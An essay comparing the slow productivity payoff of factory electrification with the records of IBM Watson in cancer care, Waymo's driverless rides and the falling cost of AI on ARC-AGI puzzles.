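In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this line shaft to shorter shafts, which other belts connected to the machines. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floor above. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the whole system turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Friction in the shafts and belts used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

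Longer shafts wasted more power, so it helped to keep the machines close to the engine. History News Network describes factories with many floors stacked around the engine. The machines on each floor stood in rows parallel to the shaft, where the belts could reach them.

The first factories to adopt electric power replaced the engine with a motor and kept the rest of their equipment. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Switching suited mills that could get cheap electricity from distant water power. It also suited small workshops, because a small steam engine burned around five times as much coal per unit of power as a large one. Big factories with efficient steam engines had little reason to switch.

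The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could now stop one department while the others kept running, and put departments in separate wings. One company estimated that its new plant used 20% to 25% less coal than its old one. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making most goods, so a 25% saving reduced the total cost by at most 0.75%.

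Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Under group drive, the machines within a department still had to line up along a shaft, and the system was most efficient when they ran at similar speeds. Suppose a part has to go through a lathe, then a drill, then another lathe. If the two lathes share a shaft and the drill is across the room, somebody has to carry the part over and back. With unit drive, a wire can carry power to a machine anywhere with little loss, so the owner can put the drill between the lathes.

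Unit drive also removed the reasons for stacking floors. Manufacturers could put the whole process on one level and move materials through it in a line. The building could also be lighter because it no longer had to support heavy shafts (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999). Removing the overhead belts made room for skylights and traveling cranes. The cranes mattered because getting a heavy piece into and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it.

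In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. Many said they got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. At 25% more output, every cost except materials falls by a fifth per unit, which is far more than anyone could save on coal. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts did.

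### Why it took forty years

The US Government Printing Office was running its presses on individual motors by 1899. Most manufacturers waited, largely because their old factories still worked, according to David and Wright.

Suppose goods from a steam-powered factory cost $100 each, of which $20 pays for the building and its shafts. A new electric factory could make them for $85, including the cost of the new building. Someone without a factory would save $15 per item by choosing electricity. But an owner who already has the steam factory can't recover the $20, so the choice is between spending $80 per item in the old factory and $85 in a new one. It makes sense to keep the old factory until it wears out or demand grows enough to need another. Some owners kept theirs for a very long time, and a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

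New factories needed things that took time to develop, too. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Unit drive also needed much more motor capacity. A single motor for a group only had to handle the average load, because the machines rarely all worked hard at once, but individual motors each had to handle their own machine's maximum. Together they often had five to seven times the capacity of the group's motor. (The electric share in the table therefore overstates how much of the work motors did in the 1920s.)

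Electricity was expensive at first, and many factories had to make their own. In 1909 they still generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity. Utilities then built larger stations with steam turbines and connected them over wider areas. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, the 1920 price was about a fifth of the 1892 price.

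Manufacturers also had to learn how to use the motors. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent them motors and gave them free engineering help, because the productivity gains didn't come automatically. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.

Nobody counted how many factories had unit drive in any given year. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities that it became the most common system after the First World War. This timing fits the productivity figures well, but the evidence for it is indirect.

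### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

Economists usually measure these gains with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short paper by the economic historian Paul David (1990), made this episode famous. It linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors that drove machines on the factory floor.

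David and Wright later found that productivity growth had sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if they shared a cause. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more. But firms that built new electric plants often brought in assembly lines, conveyors and new ways of managing workers at the same time, so some of the difference between industries may be due to those changes rather than to motors.

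Labor had also become much more expensive. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and new laws then restricted it. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use workers' time better. David and Wright think both changes were necessary for the surge. Their comparison with Britain supports this. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but their total factor productivity had grown by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. However, Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for part of that time, which could also have slowed productivity growth.

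Other economists doubt that electricity was so important. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) made new estimates for 38 industries and found that productivity growth was lower than older data had shown and spread broadly across the economy. An earlier version of their work, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, tested and rejected the idea that one dominant technology such as electricity had raised productivity everywhere. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), instead credits America's willingness to let new firms and methods destroy old ones.

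Broad growth can come from one technology that everybody uses or from many unrelated improvements, so national figures probably can't show how much electric motors contributed. More detailed data are more useful. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, collected records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Better-run firms may have electrified first, which would exaggerate the effect. *Powering Up productivity* partly avoids this problem by using distance from early hydroelectric plants, and also finds gains in labor productivity.

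Those gains came quickly, whereas the usual story is of a long wait. Both can be true if the wait was mostly for factories to adopt electricity, and those that did benefited fairly soon. Neither study shows how much of the national surge came from electricity, and David's estimate of half seems more likely to be too high than too low.

### Solow's remark and the J-curve

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, but by only 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988, while firms were buying computers in large numbers. This became known as the productivity paradox.

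Some economists thought the statistics left out the benefits, and others thought people had oversold computers. David argued that it was too early to tell. He estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1900. Many offices also used them much as the Taftville mill used its motor, running new personal computers as terminals for the old mainframe without changing how anyone worked. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, as David had hoped.

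*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why productivity might appear to get worse before it gets better. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend money on new processes and training. Statisticians count the workers who do this as an input but mostly don't count the new processes as an output, even though the processes are an investment, like a building. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first. Later it is too high, because the firm gets extra output from an investment that never appeared in the statistics.

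Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make 10 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to plan a new layout, move the machines and train the others. Then the ten return to production, and all 100 workers make 12 units a year each.

| Year | Workers making goods | Units made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
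| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,200 | 12 | 12 |

In the last column, the reorganization counts as 100 units of output a year, which is what the ten workers would otherwise have made. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. With the reorganization included, it stays flat for two years and then rises by 20%. The factory loses 200 units in total and gains 200 a year afterwards, so it makes up the loss by the end of the third year.

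Brynjolfsson and his coauthors calculate that counting this kind of investment in computer hardware and software would raise total factor productivity for the whole US economy by 15.9% at the end of 2017. Their 2018 version puts the difference at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. According to Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the same research, productivity growth slowed again after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In the United States it slowed by more than a percentage point a year, so uncounted investment in computers can explain only a small part of the US slowdown.

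AI may need less reorganization than electric motors did. Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about this in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate. Clancy, an economist, noted that electricity is hard to see on a chart of long-run American growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for over a century. Besiroglu replied that earlier kinds of automation each covered a small part of production and needed many expensive changes at once, while an AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks with fewer changes. Simply replacing workers with AI could also matter more than replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did. The motor saved factories some coal, which was a tiny part of their costs, while wages are a large part of most firms' costs. An AI that did an existing job for half the price could save a lot of money before anybody redesigned the work.

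### Telling a delay from a failure

In the first two years of the example, nobody could tell from the output figures whether the new layout would work, because a factory with a useless plan would also have ten workers off production and 10% less output. Supporters of a disappointing technology can therefore always ask for more time. David thought the history of electricity made it reasonable not to give up on computers in 1990, but he denied that this history showed a surge had to come.

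If a technology's economic benefits are only delayed, users who have finished reorganizing around it should already be doing better than the rest. This was true of electric motors, at least if the reports from 1901 and the later studies of factories are right. More time would not have helped Concorde, because British Airways already had the airports, crews and rich passengers it needed on the London to New York route, and the fares still couldn't cover the cost of the aircraft.

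New firms also help show whether old equipment is slowing adoption, because they have none to protect. Utilities found it easier to sell electric drive to companies building new plants than to those that already generated their own power, which suggests that old equipment was holding adoption back. If start-ups avoid a technology as much as established firms do, old equipment is a poor explanation for its slow adoption. Supporters should also be able to say which complement is missing and whether it is getting better or cheaper, as electric power was before the 1920s.

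People who say a technology's benefits are delayed should also say when they would give up that explanation. David showed that a cost-saving technology has its biggest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread past the halfway point. American factories reached that point with electric power around 1919, just before productivity surged. The count of users should probably include only those who have reorganized, since a motor turning an old line shaft, or a computer imitating a terminal, shows little of what the technology can do. If most users have reorganized and are still no more productive than the others, the technology probably doesn't help much, and delay isn't the explanation.

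## IBM Watson and driverless cars

In 2010 Google's experimental cars finished a set of demonstration drives in California with nobody touching the controls, and in January 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Neither achievement had a business behind it. In 2015 a supporter of either could have said that its benefits were only delayed. Watson probably looked like the better prospect then, because hospitals were already paying for it and nobody could buy a ride in a driverless car. But IBM agreed to sell its health data business in 2022, while Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million rides a week.

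### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to press a buzzer after each clue. The first to buzz gains money for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. A contestant has about three seconds to find an answer and decide whether to risk it.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's computer did this. One of its examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

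1. Watson analyzed the wording to work out what kind of answer the clue wanted, in this case a person.
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, with no internet connection, and produced several hundred possible answers.
3. A quick filter cut these to about 100.
4. For each one, it searched again for passages that mentioned both the possible answer and the terms of the clue.
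5. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. One of the passages was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, but another that compared who did what to whom preferred Nixon.
6. A final model, which had learned from old clues with known answers, combined the scores into a probability that the best answer was right.

The first versions of Watson took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM cut the time to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

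By 2010 Watson was right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues where its confidence was highest. Human winners usually got to answer 40% to 50% of the clues and were right on 85% to 95% of those. Watson's confidence estimate mattered as much as its answers. In the televised match, the correct response to the last clue of the first game was a US city. Watson answered "Toronto", but its confidence was low and it had bet only $947. It won the match easily.

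A wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* costs as much as a right one earns, so it pays to buzz at any confidence above 50%, ignoring what the other players might do. More generally, if a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, answering pays only when

confidence > L / (1 + L)

The accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile rises from 50%, when a mistake is as bad as a correct answer is good, to 95% when a mistake is 20 times as bad. Watson's 85% was enough to win a quiz, but many medical decisions would need more.

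The quiz was also easier than it looked. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or that the host had to explain. Nearly every clue had one short answer that somebody had already written down.

Ferrucci and colleagues tested whether the method worked on other questions. On TREC, a standard set of factual questions for comparing search systems, Watson's software got 51% right before they adapted it and 67% afterwards. This was a good result, but the adaptation included training on TREC questions with known answers. Cancer doctors have no comparable set of known answers, because nobody finds out what would have happened to a patient on a different treatment.

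### MD Anderson's $62 million

The day after the match aired, IBM advertised that it was looking at uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Meanwhile, David Ferrucci, the scientist who had led the project, was warning people inside the company to be careful about what they promised, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson* (Lohr, 2021).

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was one of the first hospitals to try Watson. It wanted a system that would read the records of leukemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that University of Texas auditors found the project had cost more than $62.1 million.

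Some of this was bad management. The audit found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules (The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017)), and much of the money went to outside consultants. But the project's leader, Lynda Chin, told the medical news site STAT about technical problems that better purchasing wouldn't have solved (republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*).

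Unlike *Jeopardy!* clues, which professional writers compose in tidy sentences, medical records are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes, and every doctor writes them differently. Chin's team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract useful facts from the records.

A larger obstacle was the shortage of patients to learn from. Chin said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a very big number. Sorting them by five yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether the tumor has a certain mutation, would create 32 groups averaging about 310 patients each. Sorting by ten would create 1,024 groups averaging fewer than ten patients, which is too few to compare treatments. Watson would have needed records from many hospitals, and no network existed to supply them.

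### The evidence on Watson's cancer advice

IBM's main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, was a separate project with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. STAT's reporters called it "Memorial Sloan Kettering in a portable box." The product hardly used the method that had won the quiz. A couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors decided which treatments Watson should recommend for which patients, and the software searched the medical literature mainly to supply background reading.

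The doctors had to train Watson on one cancer at a time, and it took nearly six years to cover seven. They also had to keep it up to date. The guidelines for treating advanced lung cancer once changed within a week, after a single conference presentation, and the hospital's lead trainer admitted that updating Watson was a struggle.

Most studies of the product measured how often its advice agreed with that of local doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 of them and found enormous variation:

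| Cancer and country | Patients | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian, China | 24 | 96% |
| Breast, India | 638 | 93% |
| Breast, China | 1,301 | 69% |
| Metastatic breast, China | 102 | 28% |
| Breast, South Korea | 95 | 23% |
| Stomach, China | 42 | 12% |

(Most of these studies count agreement if the doctors chose any treatment that Watson listed as either "recommended" or "for consideration".)

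Doctors and Watson often disagreed for reasons that had little to do with medical knowledge. In the Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, regulators had not yet approved some of the drugs that Watson recommended. In South Korea, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64% to 20% after insurance began to cover a newer type of drug. Korean doctors switched to it, but Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy.

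Agreement is a poor measure of quality, since it only shows that the software recommends what doctors already do. A few studies looked at survival. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30 months, compared with 16 months for the others. But doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is too old or ill for it, and such patients would die sooner whatever Watson recommended. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a study of colorectal cancer, in which patients with advanced disease had both lower agreement and shorter survival.

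Simpler software may have done better than Watson. Some hospitals used programs that turn official guidelines into a series of questions about the patient. Wu and colleagues reviewed eight studies of such programs. Agreement was at least 81% in seven of them and above 90% in most. The comparison is rough because these programs mostly followed guidelines from the country where doctors were using them, which is also the most likely reason for their success.

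In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended that a patient with severe bleeding take a drug that can cause fatal bleeding (Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018)). Watson's trainers had used hypothetical patients instead of real ones. No one reported harm to patients, and IBM replied that the documents were out of date, according to HealthExec.

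### Why hospitals didn't need it

Watson was of little use to specialists even when its advice was good. If its recommendation matched theirs, they learned nothing new. If it differed, they had to work out which was right without knowing how Watson had chosen. The hospital still needed the specialist, and it also paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson, plus the cost of connecting Watson to its records or having someone type them in. At one Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in records.

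Doctors with less training had more to gain from Watson. In an American study that Wu and colleagues cite, seeing Watson's advice raised novices' agreement with it from 63% to 88%, while breast cancer experts' agreement stayed at 81%. The system was probably most valuable at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its suggestions nearly every time. But places without specialists tend to be poor, and the hospitals that could easily afford Watson mostly didn't need it. Sloan Kettering's doctors had also based their advice on affluent New York patients.

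By 2017 just over 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, and only two in the United States had adopted it. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it was buying IBM's health data and analytics products. According to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, the price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and the deal excluded the core Watson technology. IBM had paid $2.6 billion in 2016 for Truven, one of the companies it bought to build the business. SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022) cites reports that Watson Health had about $1 billion in annual revenue but was losing money.

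### From the desert to paid rides

Driverless cars had a worse start than Watson. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off, and the best got just over seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in a little under seven hours. Six vehicles finished the 2007 race, which DARPA held on the streets of a closed air force base, where they had to obey traffic laws among other moving cars.

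Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009. Its cars completed their demonstration routes the following year. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. It took eight. In October 2020 the project, by then called Waymo, opened its service without safety drivers to the general public, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023 and dropped its waitlist there in June 2024. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by mid-2024 and 250,000 by April 2025.

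*When will AI transform the economy*, an essay on the blog andreinfante, explains this long gap by distinguishing a system's ceiling, the hardest thing it can sometimes do, from its floor, the easiest thing it sometimes gets wrong. A demonstration shows the ceiling. A car can finish a chosen route even if it is fairly unreliable, especially if its engineers have practiced on that route, but a taxi service depends on the floor.

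The essay describes a firm that translates books of 5,000 sentences. A human translation costs $18,000. Checking a good machine translation costs $6,000, and each wrong sentence that reaches print costs the firm $50 in lost business. Publishing the machine's work unchecked therefore costs $250,000 multiplied by its error rate. At a 10% error rate, that is $25,000, more than a human translation. At 5% it is $12,500, still more than checking. It drops below $6,000 only when fewer than 2.4% of sentences are wrong, so the firm has to pay a person to work on every book until the machine reaches that threshold, at which point it can stop.

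Driving works the same way, except that errors have much worse consequences. A car that needs help once in a thousand miles is far better than one that needs it every ten miles, but both need a person in the driver's seat, so the labor costs the same.

### Why 99% is useless

At 500,000 rides a week, even a very high success rate leaves a lot of failures:

| Success rate per ride | Failures |
|---|---|
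| 99% | 714 a day |
| 99.9% | 71 a day |
| 99.99% | 7 a day |
| 99.999% | 5 a week |
| 99.9999% | 1 every two weeks |

If a failure means a crash, no city would put up with 714 a day, or even with seven.

Each step down the table is harder than the one before because engineers solve the most common problems first. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car encounters each kind once in a million miles on average. The car then encounters one of them about every 1,000 miles. Solving 100 of them reduces failures by only 10%, and an engineering team has to drive about a million miles to see any particular one. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year also encounters about one a month, usually for the first time, and handles it by understanding what is going on.

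The consequences of a failure depend on whether the car detects the problem and can stop and ask for help. Waymo's remote assistants don't steer the car. They look through its cameras and answer questions, such as whether it may cross a line to get around a parked truck. If 714 cars a day stopped safely and each took three minutes of an assistant's time, the work would take about 36 hours a day, or five people's shifts. It is therefore good enough for 99% of rides to need no help, as long as the car stops safely and asks for help in nearly all of the other 1%.

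Relying on people to help driverless cars works less well when many cars need help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. There were so many requests that some cars blocked intersections while they waited.

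### What one ride costs

Waymo doesn't publish the cost of a ride, but a rough estimate is possible. It discloses its ride volume, and its latest recall covers 4,488 vehicles, so each car gives about 16 rides a day. The table below assumes that a car lasts five years.

| Item | Cost per ride | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | $5.14 | Outside estimates of around $150,000 per car |
| Remote assistance | $1.05 | Staffing disclosed by Waymo, pay assumed to be $30 an hour |
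| Cleaning | $0.94 | Assumed half an hour of work per car per day |
| Charging | $0.80 | Assumed 8 miles per ride, including empty driving, at 10 cents a mile |
| Mapping | $1.73 | Assumed $3 million a year for each of 15 metropolitan areas |
| Insurance | $1.71 | Assumed $10,000 per car per year |
| Total | $11.37 | |

The staffing figure comes from early 2026, when Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which would cost at least twice as much per ride. The total excludes depot rent, customer service, interest and the crews who go out to stuck cars, so the true total is probably a few dollars higher.

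In 2025, the fare-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost passengers $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber. That fare covers the cost of a ride without a safety driver. A safety driver who earned $25 an hour and gave two rides an hour would add $12.50 to that cost, bringing it to about $24, and Waymo would lose money on the average ride. The last improvements in reliability were worth much more than the earlier ones because they let Waymo remove the driver.

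The vehicle is the largest cost per ride, and the amount depends on how many rides the car gives each day. At eight rides a day instead of 16, the vehicle would cost $10.27 per ride. British Airways had the same problem with idle Concordes. A cheaper car would also reduce the cost per ride. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, says its latest robotaxi costs about $28,000, which would be less than $1 per ride over the same life.

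These figures exclude engineering costs. If Waymo spent $2 billion a year on engineering, that would add $77 to each ride at the present volume and less than $8 at ten times the volume. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, doesn't report Waymo's results separately, but the group of businesses that includes it lost $4.4 billion in 2024. A profit on each ride would therefore not make Waymo profitable yet.

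### The position in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. Although the analysis is Waymo's own, the difference is far too large to be chance. It is still hard to say much about deaths, because American drivers average roughly one per 80 million miles, or only three or four over 270 million.

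The injury figures also leave out mistakes that hurt no one. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involving highway patrol cars occurred on Highway 280 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a set of fixes. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had been driving on them, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

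Waymo issued two recalls the following week, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to the filing, cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and there is no final fix yet (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Even if all 11 had happened in the same week, that would be about one ride in 45,000, yet it was enough to close the freeways to Waymo's cars. A remote assistant would have recognized a closed lane at once, but the cars drove in without requesting help.

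A software update doesn't always get rid of a rare problem, either. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. A year later federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents they knew about happened after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Neither the school bus problem nor the closed lanes had caused a reported collision.

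A single serious failure can ruin a company that has earned little trust. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise might have survived the accident if it had been open with the regulator, though it was also losing a lot of money.

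Tesla is trying to run robotaxis with much cheaper hardware, relying on cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo uses. It started a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began to remove those employees from some cars in January 2026. If cameras are enough, Tesla could build robotaxis for far less than Waymo has paid. But so far it has much less driverless experience than Waymo, and so less evidence that its approach works.

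Chinese companies are closer to Waymo's scale. Baidu's service reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about the same as Waymo's volume that spring. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou were covering their own costs, with about 23 rides and 299 yuan ($42) of revenue per car per day. That is less than $2 a ride, so the cars and staff must be very cheap. As with Waymo, the claim includes the cost of running the cars but not of developing them.

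Driverless cars have not transformed the economy yet. Uber's customers took about 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025, including deliveries, or around 270 million a week. Waymo's rides are about 0.2% of that.

### A test and a job

Patience explains part of the difference between Watson and Waymo. Alphabet funded about eleven years of work before the public could ride without a safety driver, while IBM was selling cancer advice within about three years of Watson's appearance on Jeopardy! But IBM also spent years and billions of dollars on Watson Health, and more time and money might not have helped.

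A more important difference was that the driving tests resembled the job. The cars in the 2007 race had to do a simple version of what a taxi driver does, and the remaining work, though enormous, was mostly to make them do it more reliably and in more places. Watson's quiz tested whether a computer could find a fact that somebody had written down. Oncologists rarely lack such facts. They struggle more with deciding what to do for a particular patient when the evidence is thin, which the quiz did not test.

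Engineers could also tell whether a car was improving. They knew within the hour whether it had completed a drive safely, so every mile added to the evidence. The results of cancer treatment may take years to appear, and Watson's trainers didn't use them anyway. They taught it what Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred rather than which patients survived, so having more customers didn't improve its advice.

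A car that drives well enough replaces the driver, who is usually the largest cost of a taxi ride, whereas Watson didn't replace anyone even at its best. Watson might have done more good as a cheap reference tool for hospitals without specialists, but IBM had told investors to expect a $200 billion market.

Waymo's expansion is also easier to repeat than Watson's was. Waymo needs a map, a depot and a permit for each new city, but most of what its software has learned about pedestrians and traffic in Phoenix applies in Miami. Watson needed new training for each type of cancer and adjustments for each country's drugs and insurance rules. After doctors in Thailand added their own guidelines to the system, they wondered why they should pay for it to repeat those guidelines.

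## What it costs to run AI at human level

Waymo's rides were expensive to provide until its software could replace the human driver. OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem in December 2024. Its o3 model solved difficult puzzles without human help, but when it performed at its best, it cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as a person.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

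ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried an early version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. It got 75.7% right with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, so 1,024 attempts at a single puzzle used about 57 million.

OpenAI had not put this model on sale, so ARC Prize had to borrow a price from other models. It has since changed that price twice:

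| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

(ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for 1,024 attempts at first, but said they took 172 times as much computing. The March figures follow from the price per token.)

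The tenfold increase in March made news, but ARC Prize later reversed most of it. The number of tokens never changed.

ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle. At the latest prices, o3 therefore cost about 5 times as much as a person when it made six attempts per puzzle, and about 900 times as much when it made 1,024. The extra attempts solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 and added $453,000 in costs, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

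OpenAI never sold the December version of o3. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing per question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored between 41% and 53% on the two settings that usually returned an answer.

### How fast the price fell

In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same test at $11.64 per puzzle. The software developer Willison quotes ARC Prize's estimate that this was about 390 times more efficient than o3 was a year earlier. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at $0.67 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Adjusted for the success rate, that is about 76 cents per correct answer, much less than a person costs.

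The figure of 390 depends on which price ARC Prize borrowed for o3. The first price it used would have made the improvement about 290-fold, and the March price about 2,900-fold. The figure also starts from a very wasteful run. Measured from o3's six-attempt run, the cost fell from $26 to $0.67 in about 18 months, or roughly twelvefold per year. That understates the improvement, because Opus 4.8 also solved more puzzles. A fair rate of improvement for this test is probably between 12-fold and 390-fold per year.

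Ordinary work may not get cheaper as quickly as solving ARC puzzles, because developers have had years to practice on the public puzzles, and OpenAI had trained the early o3 on three-quarters of one public set. But prices have also fallen quickly on broader tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tasks into an index. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, matched the index score of GPT-6 Astra, then about 11 weeks old, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two models are not equally good at everything. Sol did slightly worse on coding tasks than the model it replaced, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers.

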